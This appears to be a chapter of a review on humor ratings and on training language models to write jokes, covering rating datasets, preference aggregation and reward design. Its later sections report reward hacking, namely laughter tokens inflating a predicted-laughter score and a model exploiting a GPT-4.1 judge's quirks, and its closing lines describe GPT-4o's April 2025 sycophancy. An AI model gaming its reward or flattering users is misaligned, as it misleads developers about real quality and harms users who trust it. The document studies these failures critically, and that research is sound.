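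Tikhonov and Ivanov's system ranked lower in Spanish than in Chinese, but that doesn't show a cultural mismatch either, since RAGthoven had the highest Spanish rating with English prompts. IberLEF (2026), an evaluation campaign for Spanish and related languages, announced another contest with head-to-head votes on headline jokes, which could show whether such differences persist with new voters.

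Testing for cultural differences would require votes from each language. Researchers could collect a few thousand choices between Chinese jokes, derive a new list of features from them, and use the votes to learn new weights for both this list and the English one. If the English list with Chinese weights predicted new Chinese votes as well as the Chinese list did, the English features would also apply to Chinese jokes. If the original English weights did equally well, the two groups of voters would have similar tastes, at least for jokes of this kind.

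## Jokes rated across countries and age groups, and ways to combine the ratings

Voters in the English, Spanish and Chinese contests judged different jokes, so their votes can't show whether their tastes differ. Comparing tastes requires ratings of the same jokes by different people, and a record of which person or group gave each rating. Three older projects collected such data. LaughLab asked visitors for their nationality, Jester linked each person's ratings of up to 100 jokes, and HaHackathon paid equal numbers of raters from four age groups.

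A developer who wants a single score for each joke can combine such ratings in several reasonable ways, which can pick different winners.

### LaughLab's search for the world's funniest joke

In September 2001 Richard Wiseman, a psychologist at the University of Hertfordshire, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science opened a website where anyone could submit jokes and rate other people's. Visitors gave their gender, age and nationality and then rated five random jokes, according to DW's *Laughter in the Lab* (2002). They used a five-point scale called the Giggleometer.

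By October 2002 the site had collected over 40,000 jokes and around 2 million votes, according to Guinness World Records' *Largest internet joke vote*. Reported participant numbers range from more than 100,000 (DW) to over 350,000 (VICE's *A Psychologist Once Set Out to Find the World's Funniest Joke*). The higher figure fits the vote count better, since 2 million votes at five per visit would take 400,000 visits.

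In the winning joke, a hunter phones the emergency services because his friend has collapsed and seems to be dead. The operator tells him to make sure first. A shot rings out, and the hunter asks what to do next. Wiseman said at the time that the joke appealed to men and women, young and old, in many countries.

BusinessMirror's *The world's funniest joke* (2022) ranks the ten countries that rated the most jokes by how funny they found them. Germany came first, followed by France and Denmark, with the United States eighth and Canada last. Participants from Britain, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand preferred wordplay, while Americans and Canadians liked jokes in which someone looks stupid. French, Danish and Belgian participants liked surreal jokes, such as one about a dog who sends a telegram of nine "woofs" and turns down a tenth because it would make no sense.

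Germany may have come first because German visitors used the top of the scale more freely, or because the Germans who sought out a British joke website were unusually fond of jokes, so its rank doesn't prove that Germans laugh most easily. Radiolab's *A Joke's a Joke the World Around?* (2010) calls the results "extremely skewed" because they include only people willing and able to rate jokes online. A ranking in CORDIS's *Science and society initiative shows Germans have best sense of humour* also has Germany and France on top, but Belgium is third instead of seventh and Denmark is missing from the top ten.

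Each country's favorite joke on the site is even less certain. Two million votes on 40,000 jokes average 50 votes per joke. A country that cast 5% of the votes would have given each joke an average of two or three, so few that a joke could come top by luck. The team removed rude jokes, which left more votes for the rest, but probably not enough to solve the problem. The preferences for wordplay or surreal jokes are more reliable because they combine ratings of many jokes.

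Because visitors received jokes at random, Wiseman's team could also test how changing a joke affected its ratings. Wiseman told Radiolab's *The Funniest Joke in the World* (2024) about a joke in which one cow says "moo" and the other replies that it was about to say that. His team added versions with other animals to the database, and the version with ducks was rated funniest. If each version got enough votes, the animal and its noise must have made the difference. This supports the idea that small changes in wording matter a lot in jokes.

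### Newer comparisons between cultures

The 2024 program also describes a survey of thousands of people in 28 countries. People in Indonesia and Japan tended to make fun of themselves, while Russia and Estonia scored high on humor that teases or belittles others, but the researchers found more similarities than differences between countries. The survey asked how people use humor, though, and two people who both like teasing their friends may still disagree about a particular joke.

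Grouping ratings by country or language can also hide differences within each group. A pilot study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Computational Humor (CHum 2026)*, edited by Miller, Amir and colleagues (2026), tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 13 jokes in Egyptian, Levantine, Gulf, Tunisian and Iraqi Arabic. The models repeatedly had trouble with sarcasm, dialect words, cultural references and shifts between formal and everyday speech. Thirteen jokes are too few to measure how often models fail, but they show why training one reward model for all Arabic speakers could be a mistake, since a joke that depends on a Tunisian word may puzzle a reader in Iraq.

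A low rating from a reader who didn't understand the joke would mean something different from a low rating from one who understood it and disliked it. An explanation or a better translation could help only the first reader, but most votes on jokes don't record whether the reader understood.

### Jester: predicting one person's taste from ten jokes

Jester is a website that recommends jokes. Its users click on a bar to rate each joke from −10 to +10. *Eigentaste* (Goldberg, Roeder and colleagues, 2001) reports about 2.5 million ratings from 57,000 users. *Jester 1* (kidzik, 2011) gives a later total of more than 4.1 million ratings from 73,421 users.

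The site has only 100 jokes, so it has far more ratings per joke than LaughLab. It works as follows:

1. Every new user rates the same ten jokes.
2. A statistical method called principal component analysis reduces the ten ratings to two numbers that preserve as much of the variation between users as possible. In Jester's data, two numbers keep about half of it.
3. These numbers place the user on a map, which the software has divided into 40 cells.
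4. The software recommends the jokes that earlier users in the same cell rated highest.

The researchers compared this with predicting a joke's overall average for everyone. The overall average was off from a user's actual rating by 4.1 points on the 20-point scale, and the average for the user's cell was off by 3.7, so using personal information reduced the error by only about 8%. Random guesses from a bell curve with a typical spread would be off by about 5.6 points.

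Some of that 8% may have nothing to do with taste in jokes. If some people rate everything highly, the software can detect this from their first ten ratings and predict high ratings for the other 90 jokes. That makes the predictions more accurate but doesn't help to choose a joke. Goldberg and colleagues adjusted for each joke's average but not for each user's, and could not find an intuitive meaning for the two numbers. Subtracting each user's average before the analysis would show how much of the gain comes from taste.

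The small gain doesn't prove that people have similar taste, either. Predicting from the single most similar user gave an error of about 4.8 points, which was worse than using the overall average. Averaging the 80 most similar users reduced the error to 3.7. One person's rating seems to be very noisy, or ten jokes may be too few to find someone who shares the user's taste.

Goldberg and colleagues also criticize an earlier finding that people largely agree about jokes. The data came from an online humor forum where 75% of the jokes got the lowest possible rating. Two readers who dislike nearly everything will have similar ratings even if they disagree about the few jokes they enjoy. Most New Yorker captions also get "unfunny" votes, so agreement about them could look high for the same reason.

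Jester's users chose to visit the site, many after news stories about it, and the data don't include their nationality or age. The researchers also tried to leave out highly offensive jokes, so neither Jester nor LaughLab can show much about disagreements over offense.

### HaHackathon: age, offense and controversy

Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2021) deliberately included such jokes in *SemEval-2021 Task 7*. Their contest, HaHackathon, used 10,000 English texts, including 8,000 tweets and 2,000 jokes from a collection of short jokes. All the short jokes contain a word associated with hate speech, and in half of them that word names the joke's target. For example, one joke insults a fat woman who works at McDonald's, while another mentions "a fat guy" who turns out to be Santa. Including jokes where the word doesn't name the target makes it harder for a program to detect offense by looking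 only for certain words.

The researchers recruited native English speakers in the United States through Prolific. Each text got 20 ratings, five from each of the age groups 18–25, 26–40, 41–55 and 56–70. Raters said whether the text was meant to be funny and whether it was generally offensive. If they answered "yes" to either question, they rated how funny or offensive it was from 1 to 5. They could also answer "I don't get it", which separates confusion from dislike, but that answer counts as a zero in the average.

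Raters agreed less about how funny the texts were (0.124, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than about how offensive they were (0.518). The same people gave both ratings, so the gap can't come from using different raters. It may partly come from the texts, because the offense ratings included thousands of harmless tweets, which are easy to agree on, while the funniness ratings covered only texts that raters recognized as jokes.

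The agreement figures combine all four age groups, so they can't be used to tell disagreement between age groups from disagreement within them. Five ratings are also too few to compare ages on a single joke, because with a typical spread the standard error of the difference between two age groups would be about 0.85 points. Averages over hundreds of similar jokes could still reveal a reliable difference.

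The contest also asked programs to predict which jokes were controversial, meaning that their ratings varied more than those of the median joke in the training set. The official score, F1, combines the share of controversial jokes a program finds with how often its "controversial" labels are right. The programs did very badly. Five of the top ten teams had an F1 of 0.624 and 45.4% accuracy, exactly what a program would get by calling every joke controversial. The winner had an F1 of 0.630 and 49.4% accuracy, which is below the 54.6% accuracy a program would get by calling no joke controversial.

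The poor results are partly due to errors in the labels. With 20 ratings, the measured variance of a typical joke can easily be off by half a point, so many jokes near the cutoff of 1.79 must have been mislabeled by chance. The programs also used models such as BERT, which are far weaker than current ones.

Offensiveness and controversy were almost uncorrelated (0.07). The correlation should have been much higher if half the raters had loved the offensive jokes and half had hated them. Among the short jokes, raters tended to find the more offensive ones less funny, with a correlation of −0.42 between offense and funniness. Among the tweets, the two were almost unrelated.

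The rating form could hide some disagreement, because a rater too offended to accept that a text was meant as a joke could answer "no" to the first question and be left out of the funniness average. The researchers also asked whether raters felt personally offended, but did not use the answers in the contest. Those answers could help show whether particular people, or whole age groups, object to jokes that others enjoy.

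### Two jokes and two groups

A small example shows how the method of combining ratings can decide the winner. Suppose that 60% of voters belong to group 1 and 40% to group 2. Everyone rates two jokes, P and Q, from 1 for unfunny to 3 for funny:

| | Joke P | Joke Q |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (60% of voters) | 3 | 2 |
| Group 2 (40% of voters) | 1 | 3 |
| Average rating | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Share rating it "funny" | 60% | 40% |
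| Share choosing it head to head | 60% | 40% |
| Rating by the less happy group | 1 | 2 |

Joke P wins the head-to-head vote and gets more "funny" ratings. Joke Q has the higher average rating, and the lower of its two group ratings is higher than the lower of P's.

The way votes are collected can therefore determine which joke in a preference pair is labeled the winner. P would win on a site like Humor Arena, where people choose between two jokes. The New Yorker pairs are labeled by average rating, so Q would win there, and the pair would pass the three-deviation rule once each joke had about 270 ratings. On Reddit, P would win if people upvoted only jokes they found funny. If they also upvoted jokes they found somewhat funny, everyone would upvote Q.

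A good argument for the average is that it takes account of how much people like each joke. Group 2's preference for Q is twice as strong as group 1's preference for P, provided a point means the same to both groups. If group 2 uses the ends of the scale more freely, its preference may be no stronger. Rescaling each group's ratings to have the same spread would make P the winner, because only the sizes of the groups would then matter. LaughLab's country ranking has the same problem, since nobody knows whether a German who gave a joke a 4 was more amused than a Canadian who gave it a 3.

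### Standard preference training and the Borda count

Most preference pairs don't include the voter's group. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context" and prove that, under certain conditions, standard preference training ranks outputs by their Borda count. This count gives an item a point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. A joke's score is therefore the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over all its rivals.

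With only P and Q, this is a majority vote. P wins 60% of the time, so its Bradley-Terry score is about 0.4 higher than Q's.

Now add joke R, which group 1 rates 1 and group 2 rates 2. Everyone prefers Q to R. Group 1 prefers P to R, and group 2 prefers R to P. The win shares are:

- **P:** 60% against Q and 60% against R, for an average of 60%.
- **Q:** 40% against P and 100% against R, for an average of 70%.
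- **R:** 40% against P and 0% against Q, for an average of 20%.

Q now ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind about P or Q. If the training data contain each of the three pairs equally often, the fitted Bradley-Terry model puts Q about 0.3 ahead of P. It predicts that 58% of voters prefer Q to P, but 60% prefer P.

This happens because a single list of scores can't match all three results. Training finds the scores with the smallest total penalty, and with those scores each joke's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A joke with a higher score always has more predicted wins, so the scores rank the jokes in the same order as their win totals. Q has the most wins because it beats R so easily.

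The result holds only if every pair is equally likely to appear in the training data and the same mix of voters judges each pair. There must also be enough votes, and the reward model must be flexible enough to give each joke whatever score fits best.

Real data rarely meet all of these conditions. Most of the New Yorker pairs contain captions with very different averages, and LitBench leaves out every pair in which the older story won. If group 2 judged most of the pairs containing P, P would look worse than it does in the full population. A reward model also has to score jokes from their text, so it can't always give two similar jokes the scores that fit their votes. The Borda count therefore describes what training tends to do, and is exact only when all the conditions hold.

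Adding weak jokes to the training data can change the order of the good ones, because a joke then gets credit for beating the weak ones by a wide margin. A developer who cares about the order of the best jokes should check it against direct comparisons between them.

Another option is to leave out the cases where people disagree. In *Does Bigger Mean Funnier?*, from the 2026 workshop proceedings, Agrawal and Mamidi compared jokes on 50 themes by five Qwen3 models of different sizes. Human raters found no significant overall difference in quality. On only the themes where the raters agreed, they preferred the largest model's jokes (p = 0.039).

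This filtering can reveal a difference that noise had hidden, though one result just under the usual significance threshold is weak evidence. It also removes the cases where taste matters, such as the pair P and Q, so the reward model would learn nothing about either group's preference between them.

### Predicting the whole spread of ratings

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each output. One version predicts an average and a spread, and another predicts the probability of each score level. Both can learn from ordinary preference pairs without data on who voted. When individual ratings are available, a developer can train the model on them directly, and The New Yorker's counts for each button would be enough for this.

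An ideal model would predict that 60% of people give joke P a 3 and 40% give it a 1, and that 60% give joke Q a 2 and 40% give it a 3. The developer can then decide what to favor. P might suit a comedy night because more people would find it funny, while Q might suit a greeting card for a whole office because nobody would find it unfunny.

But separate ranges for the two jokes don't show that the people who love P are the ones who find Q only somewhat funny. If we draw each joke's rating independently from its range and settle ties by coin toss, P beats Q 48% of the time, while the true figure is 60%. A developer can use the spread to see that people disagree about a joke, but not to find a second joke for the people who disliked the first.

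Predicting the spread of ratings is also harder than predicting the average. HaHackathon's programs could estimate how funny a joke was on average, but they were very poor at identifying controversial jokes. A good test of a current model would be to predict how many people pressed each of the New Yorker's rating buttons for new captions, then compare those predictions with ones based on the average alone. The top captions each have hundreds of ratings, which would make the labels much more reliable than HaHackathon's.

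### One reward model for each group

If the data include each voter's group, a developer can train a separate reward model for each group. The model for group 1 would score P higher than Q, and the model for group 2 would do the reverse. When the readers' group is known, best-of-N can use that group's model to select a joke for them.

Training on the target audience's votes helps when there are enough of them, as it did for GPT-4o on New Yorker captions. But one audience's votes can be nearly useless for predicting another's, as Tikhonov and Ivanov found with Reddit.

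Splitting the votes leaves less data for each group. If all 20 of HaHackathon's raters score a typical joke, the standard error of the average is about 0.3 points, compared with about 0.6 for one age group's five raters. The age group's own average predicts its taste better than the overall average only if the group's true opinion differs from everyone's by more than about half a point. For smaller differences, the extra noise in the group's average adds more error than ignoring the difference would.

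A reward model can reduce this problem by learning from many jokes at once. It can also share most of its weights between groups and learn only the differences separately. Neither method helps a reader whose taste differs from their group's. Age and nationality are easy to record, but they may predict taste less well than past votes, which Murakami and colleagues used to sort oogiri voters into groups.

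### Helping the least satisfied group

A developer with a reward model for each group may still need one joke for everyone. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposes training the writing model to raise the reward of whichever group is currently worst off. When nobody has labeled the groups, the method can find them by assigning each voter to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, retraining each model on the votes of the people assigned to it, and repeating.

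If it has to choose one joke, this method picks Q, because Q's lowest group rating is 2 and P's is 1. A writing model can also vary its output. If it writes P a third of the time and Q the rest, both groups give an average rating of 2.33, and no other mix gives the less happy group a higher average. The overall average is also 2.33, compared with 2.4 from always writing Q, so the developer gives up a little total enjoyment for a more equal result.

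The researchers tested the method on GPT-2, a small early OpenAI model, and on Tulu 2, which has 7 billion weights. They report that it raised win rates for minority groups by more than 33% without making results worse for the majority. However, the test did not involve jokes, and its groups wanted clearly different things. Groups that differ in sense of humor may be much harder to separate.

The method needs several votes from each person to find hidden groups. The New Yorker's records link a person's votes only within a single visit, while Jester has an average of 46 ratings per user.

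A more basic problem is comparing the groups' rewards. Bradley-Terry scores reflect only the gaps between jokes within a group, so they can't show which group is happier. Ratings on a shared scale can, but only if the groups use the scale the same way. In LaughLab, Canadians gave the lowest ratings of the ten countries. If they were just stricter raters, training a model to help the least satisfied country would keep favoring Canadians' tastes even though they already enjoyed the jokes.

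Very small groups are also a problem, because a reward model trained on few votes is unreliable and this method can make training depend entirely on it. Requiring a minimum number of votes per group would make the result more stable but would leave out the smallest groups.

### Personal reward models

A personalized reward model predicts what one reader will like. Jester did a simple version of this with ten ratings, but it chose from 100 jokes that many people had already rated. A reward model for AI-written jokes has to score jokes that nobody has seen, so it must connect a reader's past choices with features of the new text, such as wordplay or an unusual ending.

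One way to do this is to train a single model on many people's votes and give it a few of each person's earlier choices. The model can then use patterns from thousands of people to interpret a new reader's first few choices. If a reader prefers Q to P, the model might predict that they will like other jokes that group 2 enjoys, without anyone having to define the group.

Jester's results are a reason to test such a system against two simple alternatives. The first is the joke's average rating, which was only 8% less accurate than Jester's personal predictions. The second adjusts that average for how generously the reader rates jokes. A personal model that can't beat the second has learned how generously the reader rates but not which jokes the reader prefers. Jester's data would allow this test, although the jokes are old and current language models may have seen many of them.

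Personalization also requires the developer to store people's choices, which can reveal more about them than their taste in jokes. New readers have to rate some jokes before they benefit. If the system keeps showing a reader the same kind of joke, it gets little information about whether they would enjoy other kinds, unless it sometimes shows a joke it predicts they will dislike.

### A joke for everyone or a joke for each group

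Wiseman told Radiolab in 2024 that LaughLab's winner was "the joke that most people didn't hate". Every group he looked at, such as men, women or Canadians, found some other joke much funnier.

A serious objection to using one score for everyone is that it can select a joke that no group likes best. Suppose there are ten groups of equal size, and each has a different favorite joke, which it rates 5 out of 5 and the other groups rate 2. Each favorite averages 2.3, so a bland joke that everyone rates 3 wins, even though each group likes its own favorite two points better. If the developer can choose only one joke, prioritizing the least satisfied group produces the same winner, because the bland joke's lowest rating is 3 and each favorite's is 2.

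LaughLab doesn't prove that averaging was the cause. The team had removed the rude jokes, which probably included many that some people loved and others hated. The hunters joke may also have received high ratings by chance. Researchers could test Wiseman's explanation by showing the hunters joke and several national favorites to new raters in each country.

Tailoring jokes to groups avoids blandness but can reward jokes at other people's expense. According to DW, men's favorite jokes in LaughLab involved aggression, sexual innuendo and putting women down. In one, a husband tells his wife to pack her bags and get out. CORDIS reports that women disliked this type of joke, but a reward model trained only on men's ratings would not learn that. The same could happen with national groups. The French tell jokes about stupid Belgians, and a model trained only on French votes would not take Belgians'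 ratings of those jokes into account.

Pooling everyone's votes gives small groups only weak protection. If a joke mocks a group that makes up 5% of voters, and they rate it 1 while everyone else rates it 3, its average is still 2.9, well above Q's. Ranking jokes by their lowest group average would give the objection proper weight, but only if the data identify that group.

A developer could instead collect offense ratings separately, as HaHackathon did, and give each audience the joke it finds funniest among those that a broad panel doesn't consider too offensive. Raters agreed about offense much more than about funniness, so a panel's average should be fairly stable. The panel would still need enough members of the groups that jokes tend to target. HaHackathon balanced its raters by age, but the 20 people who rated a particular joke may not have included anyone from the group it targeted.

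## Using predicted laughter or an AI judge in place of an audience

All of these methods need people to vote, but reinforcement learning produces new jokes faster than people can rate them. One analysis in *Comedic Fool's Gold*, by Sam Larson of Pebble ML, covers 12,800 training conversations. If each ran for ten turns, like the test conversations, and the model being trained wrote half of them, there would be 64,000 replies to score. A person spending 15 seconds on each would need about 270 hours, and training would have to wait for the scores before every update. Larson instead used a language model to predict whether a listener would laugh.

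### An office chat with a simulated listener

In each conversation, the model in training works on an office task, such as sorting a supply closet or debugging a spreadsheet. Another language model plays its partner, who sometimes teases, jokes, complains, swears or points out something odd. The model in training is instructed to reply naturally in one or two sentences. It can joke but isn't told to.

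After each reply, a third model, the audience model, continues the conversation as the partner. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so Larson can calculate the chance that the partner's next message begins with laughter instead of waiting for a laugh.

These chances are tiny, typically about one in 1.6 million in the first test. Larson therefore works with their natural logarithms, which are measured in nats. Adding one nat multiplies the probability by about 2.72. The humor score T is the average, over all replies, of

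(L + 18.4) / 18.4

where L is the logarithm of the laughter probability and negative results count as 0. A chance of one in 100 million scores 0, certain laughter scores 1, and one in 1.6 million scores about 0.22.

With this reward alone, the model might joke off topic or repeat one successful line. The training reward therefore also favors replies close in meaning to the recent conversation, and penalizes reused words, Chinese characters and text between asterisks. For testing, Larson multiplies similar ingredients into a combined score:

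C = F × (1 − S) × (1 + 0.5T) × B

F is the share of replies that stay on topic, and S measures the worst self-repetition. B is 0 if any reply contains Chinese characters or text between asterisks, and 1 otherwise. With F at 0.9, S at 0.1 and T at 0.22, a conversation scores 0.90. Making laughter 2.5 times as likely would add only 0.02, while one Chinese character would reduce the score to 0.

Larson also tried a scorer trained on the New Yorker votes. It had learned to rank new captions, but it tended to rank office replies in the opposite order from the audience model. Larson, the only reviewer, read replies on which the two disagreed and more often preferred the audience model's choice, though in some pairs neither reply was funny. The review gave no reason to trust a caption scorer in conversation, so Larson left it out of training.

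### Laughter that raises the score

Adding "Haha!" to a reply raised the laughter score by 6.4 nats on average across 500 conversations, making predicted laughter about 580 times as likely. A laughing emoji added 5.7 nats, while "Okay." added nothing. A model could therefore raise its score far more by adding laughter to its replies than by writing better ones.

Larson responded by deleting laughter from the copy of the conversation that the audience model reads. After that, "Haha!", "lol" and several similar additions had almost no effect. But the filter missed three emoji and the emoticon "xD", which still added 4.4 to 5.6 nats, and "(laughs)" still added about 2 nats, down from 7. The trained model hardly ever used the four expressions the filter missed, so they can't explain its results, but longer training could teach it to use them.

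The first version of the filter covered only the trained model's messages, but laughter from the partner also raised the score. When the partner had just laughed, leaving that laughter in the text made further laughter about 6.6 times as likely.

This matters because Larson trained the model with GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model held eight conversations from the same starting point, and GRPO reinforced those with above-average rewards. If the partner happened to laugh in one of them, GRPO could reinforce the model's replies there even if they weren't funny.

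Filtering laughter from both speakers prevented this for the expressions that the filter recognizes. It also deleted some evidence of good jokes, since a partner's laugh may be a response to one. Larson did not test whether "haha" makes a reply funnier to a person, as it sometimes might.

### A surprise test that nonsense can pass

Larson designed a separate reward for surprise, based on the idea that a joke should break an expectation and still make sense. A model first predicts an ordinary reply, then one with a twist. The program converts both predictions and the actual reply into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The actual reply passes if it is far enough from the ordinary prediction and closer to the one with the twist.

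The test passed 12 of 50 witty replies and 13 of 50 replies with their words in random order. The embeddings probably reflected which words a reply contained more than whether those words formed a sentence. The test was also poor at recognizing wit, rejecting 38 of the 50 witty replies.

A fluency check, which measures the probability a language model assigns to the wording, separated all the shuffled replies from the real ones. Larson then combined it with the surprise test, but the combination also rejected some witty replies and failed further checks, so neither version became part of the training reward. This conflict is hard to avoid because a good punchline may also use words to which a language model assigns low probability.

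### A higher score with little more humor

Larson ran three rounds of training on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with about 30 billion weights. Each round started from the model that the previous one had produced. The second gave humor twice as much weight in the reward as the first. The third used the filter on both speakers and could make more complex changes to the model. The table shows gains over the original model:

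| Test | Gain in combined score | Gain in humor score |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.059 | About 0 |
| Run 2 | 0.026 | 0.003 |
| Run 3 | 0.090 | 0.009 |
| Run 3, first repeat of the test | 0.095 | 0.0148 |
| Run 3, second repeat of the test | 0.109 | 0.009 |

Before the third run, Larson set a target of 0.015 for the humor gain. All three tests fell short, though one came within 0.0002. The average gain was 0.011, about four standard errors above zero, so training almost certainly raised the humor score. But that gain makes predicted laughter only about 22% more likely.

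Most of the 0.090 gain came from the model learning to avoid disqualification, which gives a conversation a score of 0. The number of conversations scoring 0 fell from 184 to 110 out of 1,000. The other conversations averaged about 0.8, so the 74 fewer zeros account for roughly 0.06 of the gain. The higher humor score contributed only about 0.003 directly, and the rest came from staying on topic and repeating less.

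The audience model's scores are also noisy. When Larson sent it 200 requests at once, two scores for the same conversation typically differed by 1.4 to 1.7 nats. An improvement of 0.2 nats shows up only in averages over many conversations, and this much noise would make it hard to credit the right replies during training.

No people rated the replies, so we don't know whether anyone would find the trained model funnier. We could test this by asking people to compare replies from before and after training. About 800 comparisons would usually be enough to detect a 55% preference for the new replies.

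### People's ratings after similar training

Lange's (2026) master's thesis from Gothenburg, *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals*, did include a test with people. Lange trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write captions for New Yorker cartoons, first with SFT on the top-rated tenth of the human captions and then with GRPO.

The GRPO reward combined a reward model trained on the readers' ratings with a score for surprise and relevance. A caption was surprising if a language model assigned it a low probability given the cartoon's description, and relevant if the model could easily predict the description from the caption.

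Participants ranked three captions for each of 20 cartoons: one from the best-rated tenth of the human entries, one from the SFT model and one from the GRPO model. Across 920 rankings, they strongly preferred the human captions and did not rate the GRPO captions above the SFT ones. Similarly, RLHF on New Yorker captions raised the reward without improving the captions.

Lange concludes that both parts of the reward detected incongruity but not whether the incongruity made sense. In one contest, voters preferred "Pachydermatologists" to "I prefer it to the spray," but the reward model scored the first −0.86 and the second 0.93. "Pachydermatologists" works only if the reader sees that the hunters in the drawing are skin parasites. The surprise test that passed shuffled words had a similar weakness. The thesis used a small caption-writing model that worked from descriptions, so a stronger model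 might gain more from the same reward.

### Training a model to please an AI judge

An AI judge can also score jokes directly. In the blog post *Generating the funniest joke with RL according to GPT-4.1* (2025), Qwen3-8B wrote jokes and GPT-4.1 scored them. When GPT-4.1 rated only how funny a joke was, Qwen3-8B kept repeating classics. When GPT-4.1 also rated originality, Qwen3-8B wrote absurd stories with "bonus jokes" at the end, which GPT-4.1 rated highly. The scores rose steadily, but the post's author found the jokes much less funny than the scores implied. This is only one reader's opinion, but it shows how quickly a model can learn a judge's quirks.

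Ajayi and Mitra trained HumorGen, a joke-writing model, on the jokes an LLM judge preferred. Adding DPO on that judge's preferences helped little. A second judge rated the DPO version six points above SFT alone, but that gap is well within the margin of error.

Their other method imitates all 24 jokes for each prompt but gives the better ones more weight. It is an offline version of GRPO, because it uses fixed scores instead of scoring new jokes during training. Ajayi and Mitra blame its poor result on how uneven those scores were.

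Their follow-up test counts against that explanation. When they replaced the scores with evenly spaced ranks, the model's rating fell further, from 1,093 to 955. A simpler explanation is that the formula gives every joke a positive weight, so the model learns to imitate the weak ones too, whereas SFT used only the top ten jokes for each prompt. The worse half of the jokes gets 26% of the weight with ranks, compared with about 16% with the original scores if those followed a bell curve. The offline result therefore doesn't show how well standard GRPO would work.

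People's votes give little support to the judge behind these results. The judge matched 52.4% of the individual votes, barely more than guessing. The three people in the 60-pair check all agreed on only 19 pairs, when about 15 would be expected by chance. Many of the pairs were close, so a larger audience might still have shown a preference.

### Why AI judges agree with one another

Ajayi and Mitra also built the leaderboard in *HumorRank*, where two AI judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, compared jokes by nine models. The judges' rankings of the models had a Kendall's tau of 0.889, which is the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They agreed on the order of 34 of the 36 pairs.

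The judges also agreed with each other on individual jokes, in 82.9% of 25,200 comparisons. If their errors were independent, each would have to match the audience about 91% of the time to agree that often. Even the GPT-4o model trained on New Yorker votes matched the audience on only 82% of caption pairs, and the captions in those pairs had very different ranks. The leaderboard may contain easier pairs, because its weakest model won only about 6% of its comparisons, but the judges probably also share preferences that audiences don't.

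The two judges may have agreed more often partly because they received the same prompt, which asked them to explain each choice using a fixed list of features such as incongruity, absurdity and conciseness. Two people with the same scoring guide would also agree more often, even if the guide left out what makes an audience laugh.

The way the judges were selected could also have raised their agreement with each other. Ajayi and Mitra rejected GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges for HumorGen partly because those models agreed less well with the two judges they kept.

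For the leaderboard, the researchers also rejected GPT-5 and Gemini as judges because each picked its own jokes 87.5% of the time. The Llama judge preferred Gemini's jokes only 63% of the time on the same kind of prompt, which is good evidence that Gemini favors its own jokes. The evidence of bias in GPT-5 is weak because its jokes also won 84% of their comparisons under the Llama judge.

With fewer comparisons, two judges can agree on a less reliable ranking. In *HumorRank*, when the judges saw only 8 pairs per prompt instead of 36, their rankings on one set of prompts became identical (tau of 1). But both rankings put HumorGen sixth, while the full set of comparisons had put it third or fourth. The judges had compared the same selection of pairs, so any distortion from that selection affected both rankings.

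The researchers also asked three people to judge 90 deliberately close pairs. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is meant to represent chance. Alpha was 0.42 among the people and 0.43 with the Llama judge included. *HumorRank* presents this as evidence that the judge agrees with people about as much as they agree with one another.

However, coin tosses would produce about the same figures. The researchers recorded each vote as the name of the winning model, so the formula calculates chance agreement as if voters could have picked any of the nine. If all nine won equally often, the formula would put chance agreement at one in nine. But each pair offered only two models, so two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the expected disagreement, so coin tosses would give 1 − 0.5/0.89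 = 0.44. Ties and uneven win rates would change this somewhat, but an alpha near 0.4 is not evidence that the judge shares people's taste, or even that the three people shared one another's.

The same pattern appears in Cards Against Humanity. In *Cards Against LLMs*, pairs of models chose the same punchline from ten in 21% to 45% of rounds, more often than any model matched the human player. Much of this agreement could reflect shared preferences for certain topics, such as bodily humor. For three of the five models, a formula that used only the cards' topics and positions, without the prompt, predicted the model's choice in more than a third of rounds.

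The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because two human players might not agree often either. But other evidence also points to shared tastes among models. In the Japanese oogiri study by Sakabe and colleagues, AI judges seemed to value novelty more than people did and rated AI-written answers about as highly as the best human ones. A second judge with the same preferences would make these ratings look more reliable without bringing them closer to an audience's.

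Researchers could test an AI panel by showing readers only pairs of jokes where the AI judges agree on which is funnier. If readers chose the panel's favorite 80% of the time, the panel could replace many human votes on jokes of that kind. At 52%, which is close to chance, adding more judges with the same taste wouldn't help.

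## How learning from votes on jokes differs from learning from ratings of helpful answers

The only way to check a prediction that people will laugh at a joke, or an AI judge's verdict on it, is to ask people what they find funny. If most of an audience laughs at a joke, no further fact could show that they didn't find it funny. But people's approval of a factual answer doesn't show whether it is right. If someone asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together, most raters may prefer a confident, friendly answer that is wrong. Their approval would then be misleading evidence about the effect of the medicines.

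Adding raters makes a majority vote on a factual question more accurate only if each rater is more likely to be right than wrong. If raters judge independently and each has a 60% chance of recognizing the better of two answers, a majority of 101 raters will be right about 98% of the time. If a common misconception lowers each rater's chance to 40%, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time, and a reward model trained on the votes will learn the misconception. Votes on jokes differ because when 60% of an audience prefers one joke to another, the other 40% haven't made a mistake.

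Votes can still mismeasure amusement, because voters may be swayed by earlier votes or may not be the people the jokes are for. Hiding the counts and asking the right audience reduce these errors, but they wouldn't correct the answer about the medicines. Amusement is also not quite the whole target, because a developer may also care whether a joke is original or cruel.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

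In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, excessively flattering and agreeable, a fault known as sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

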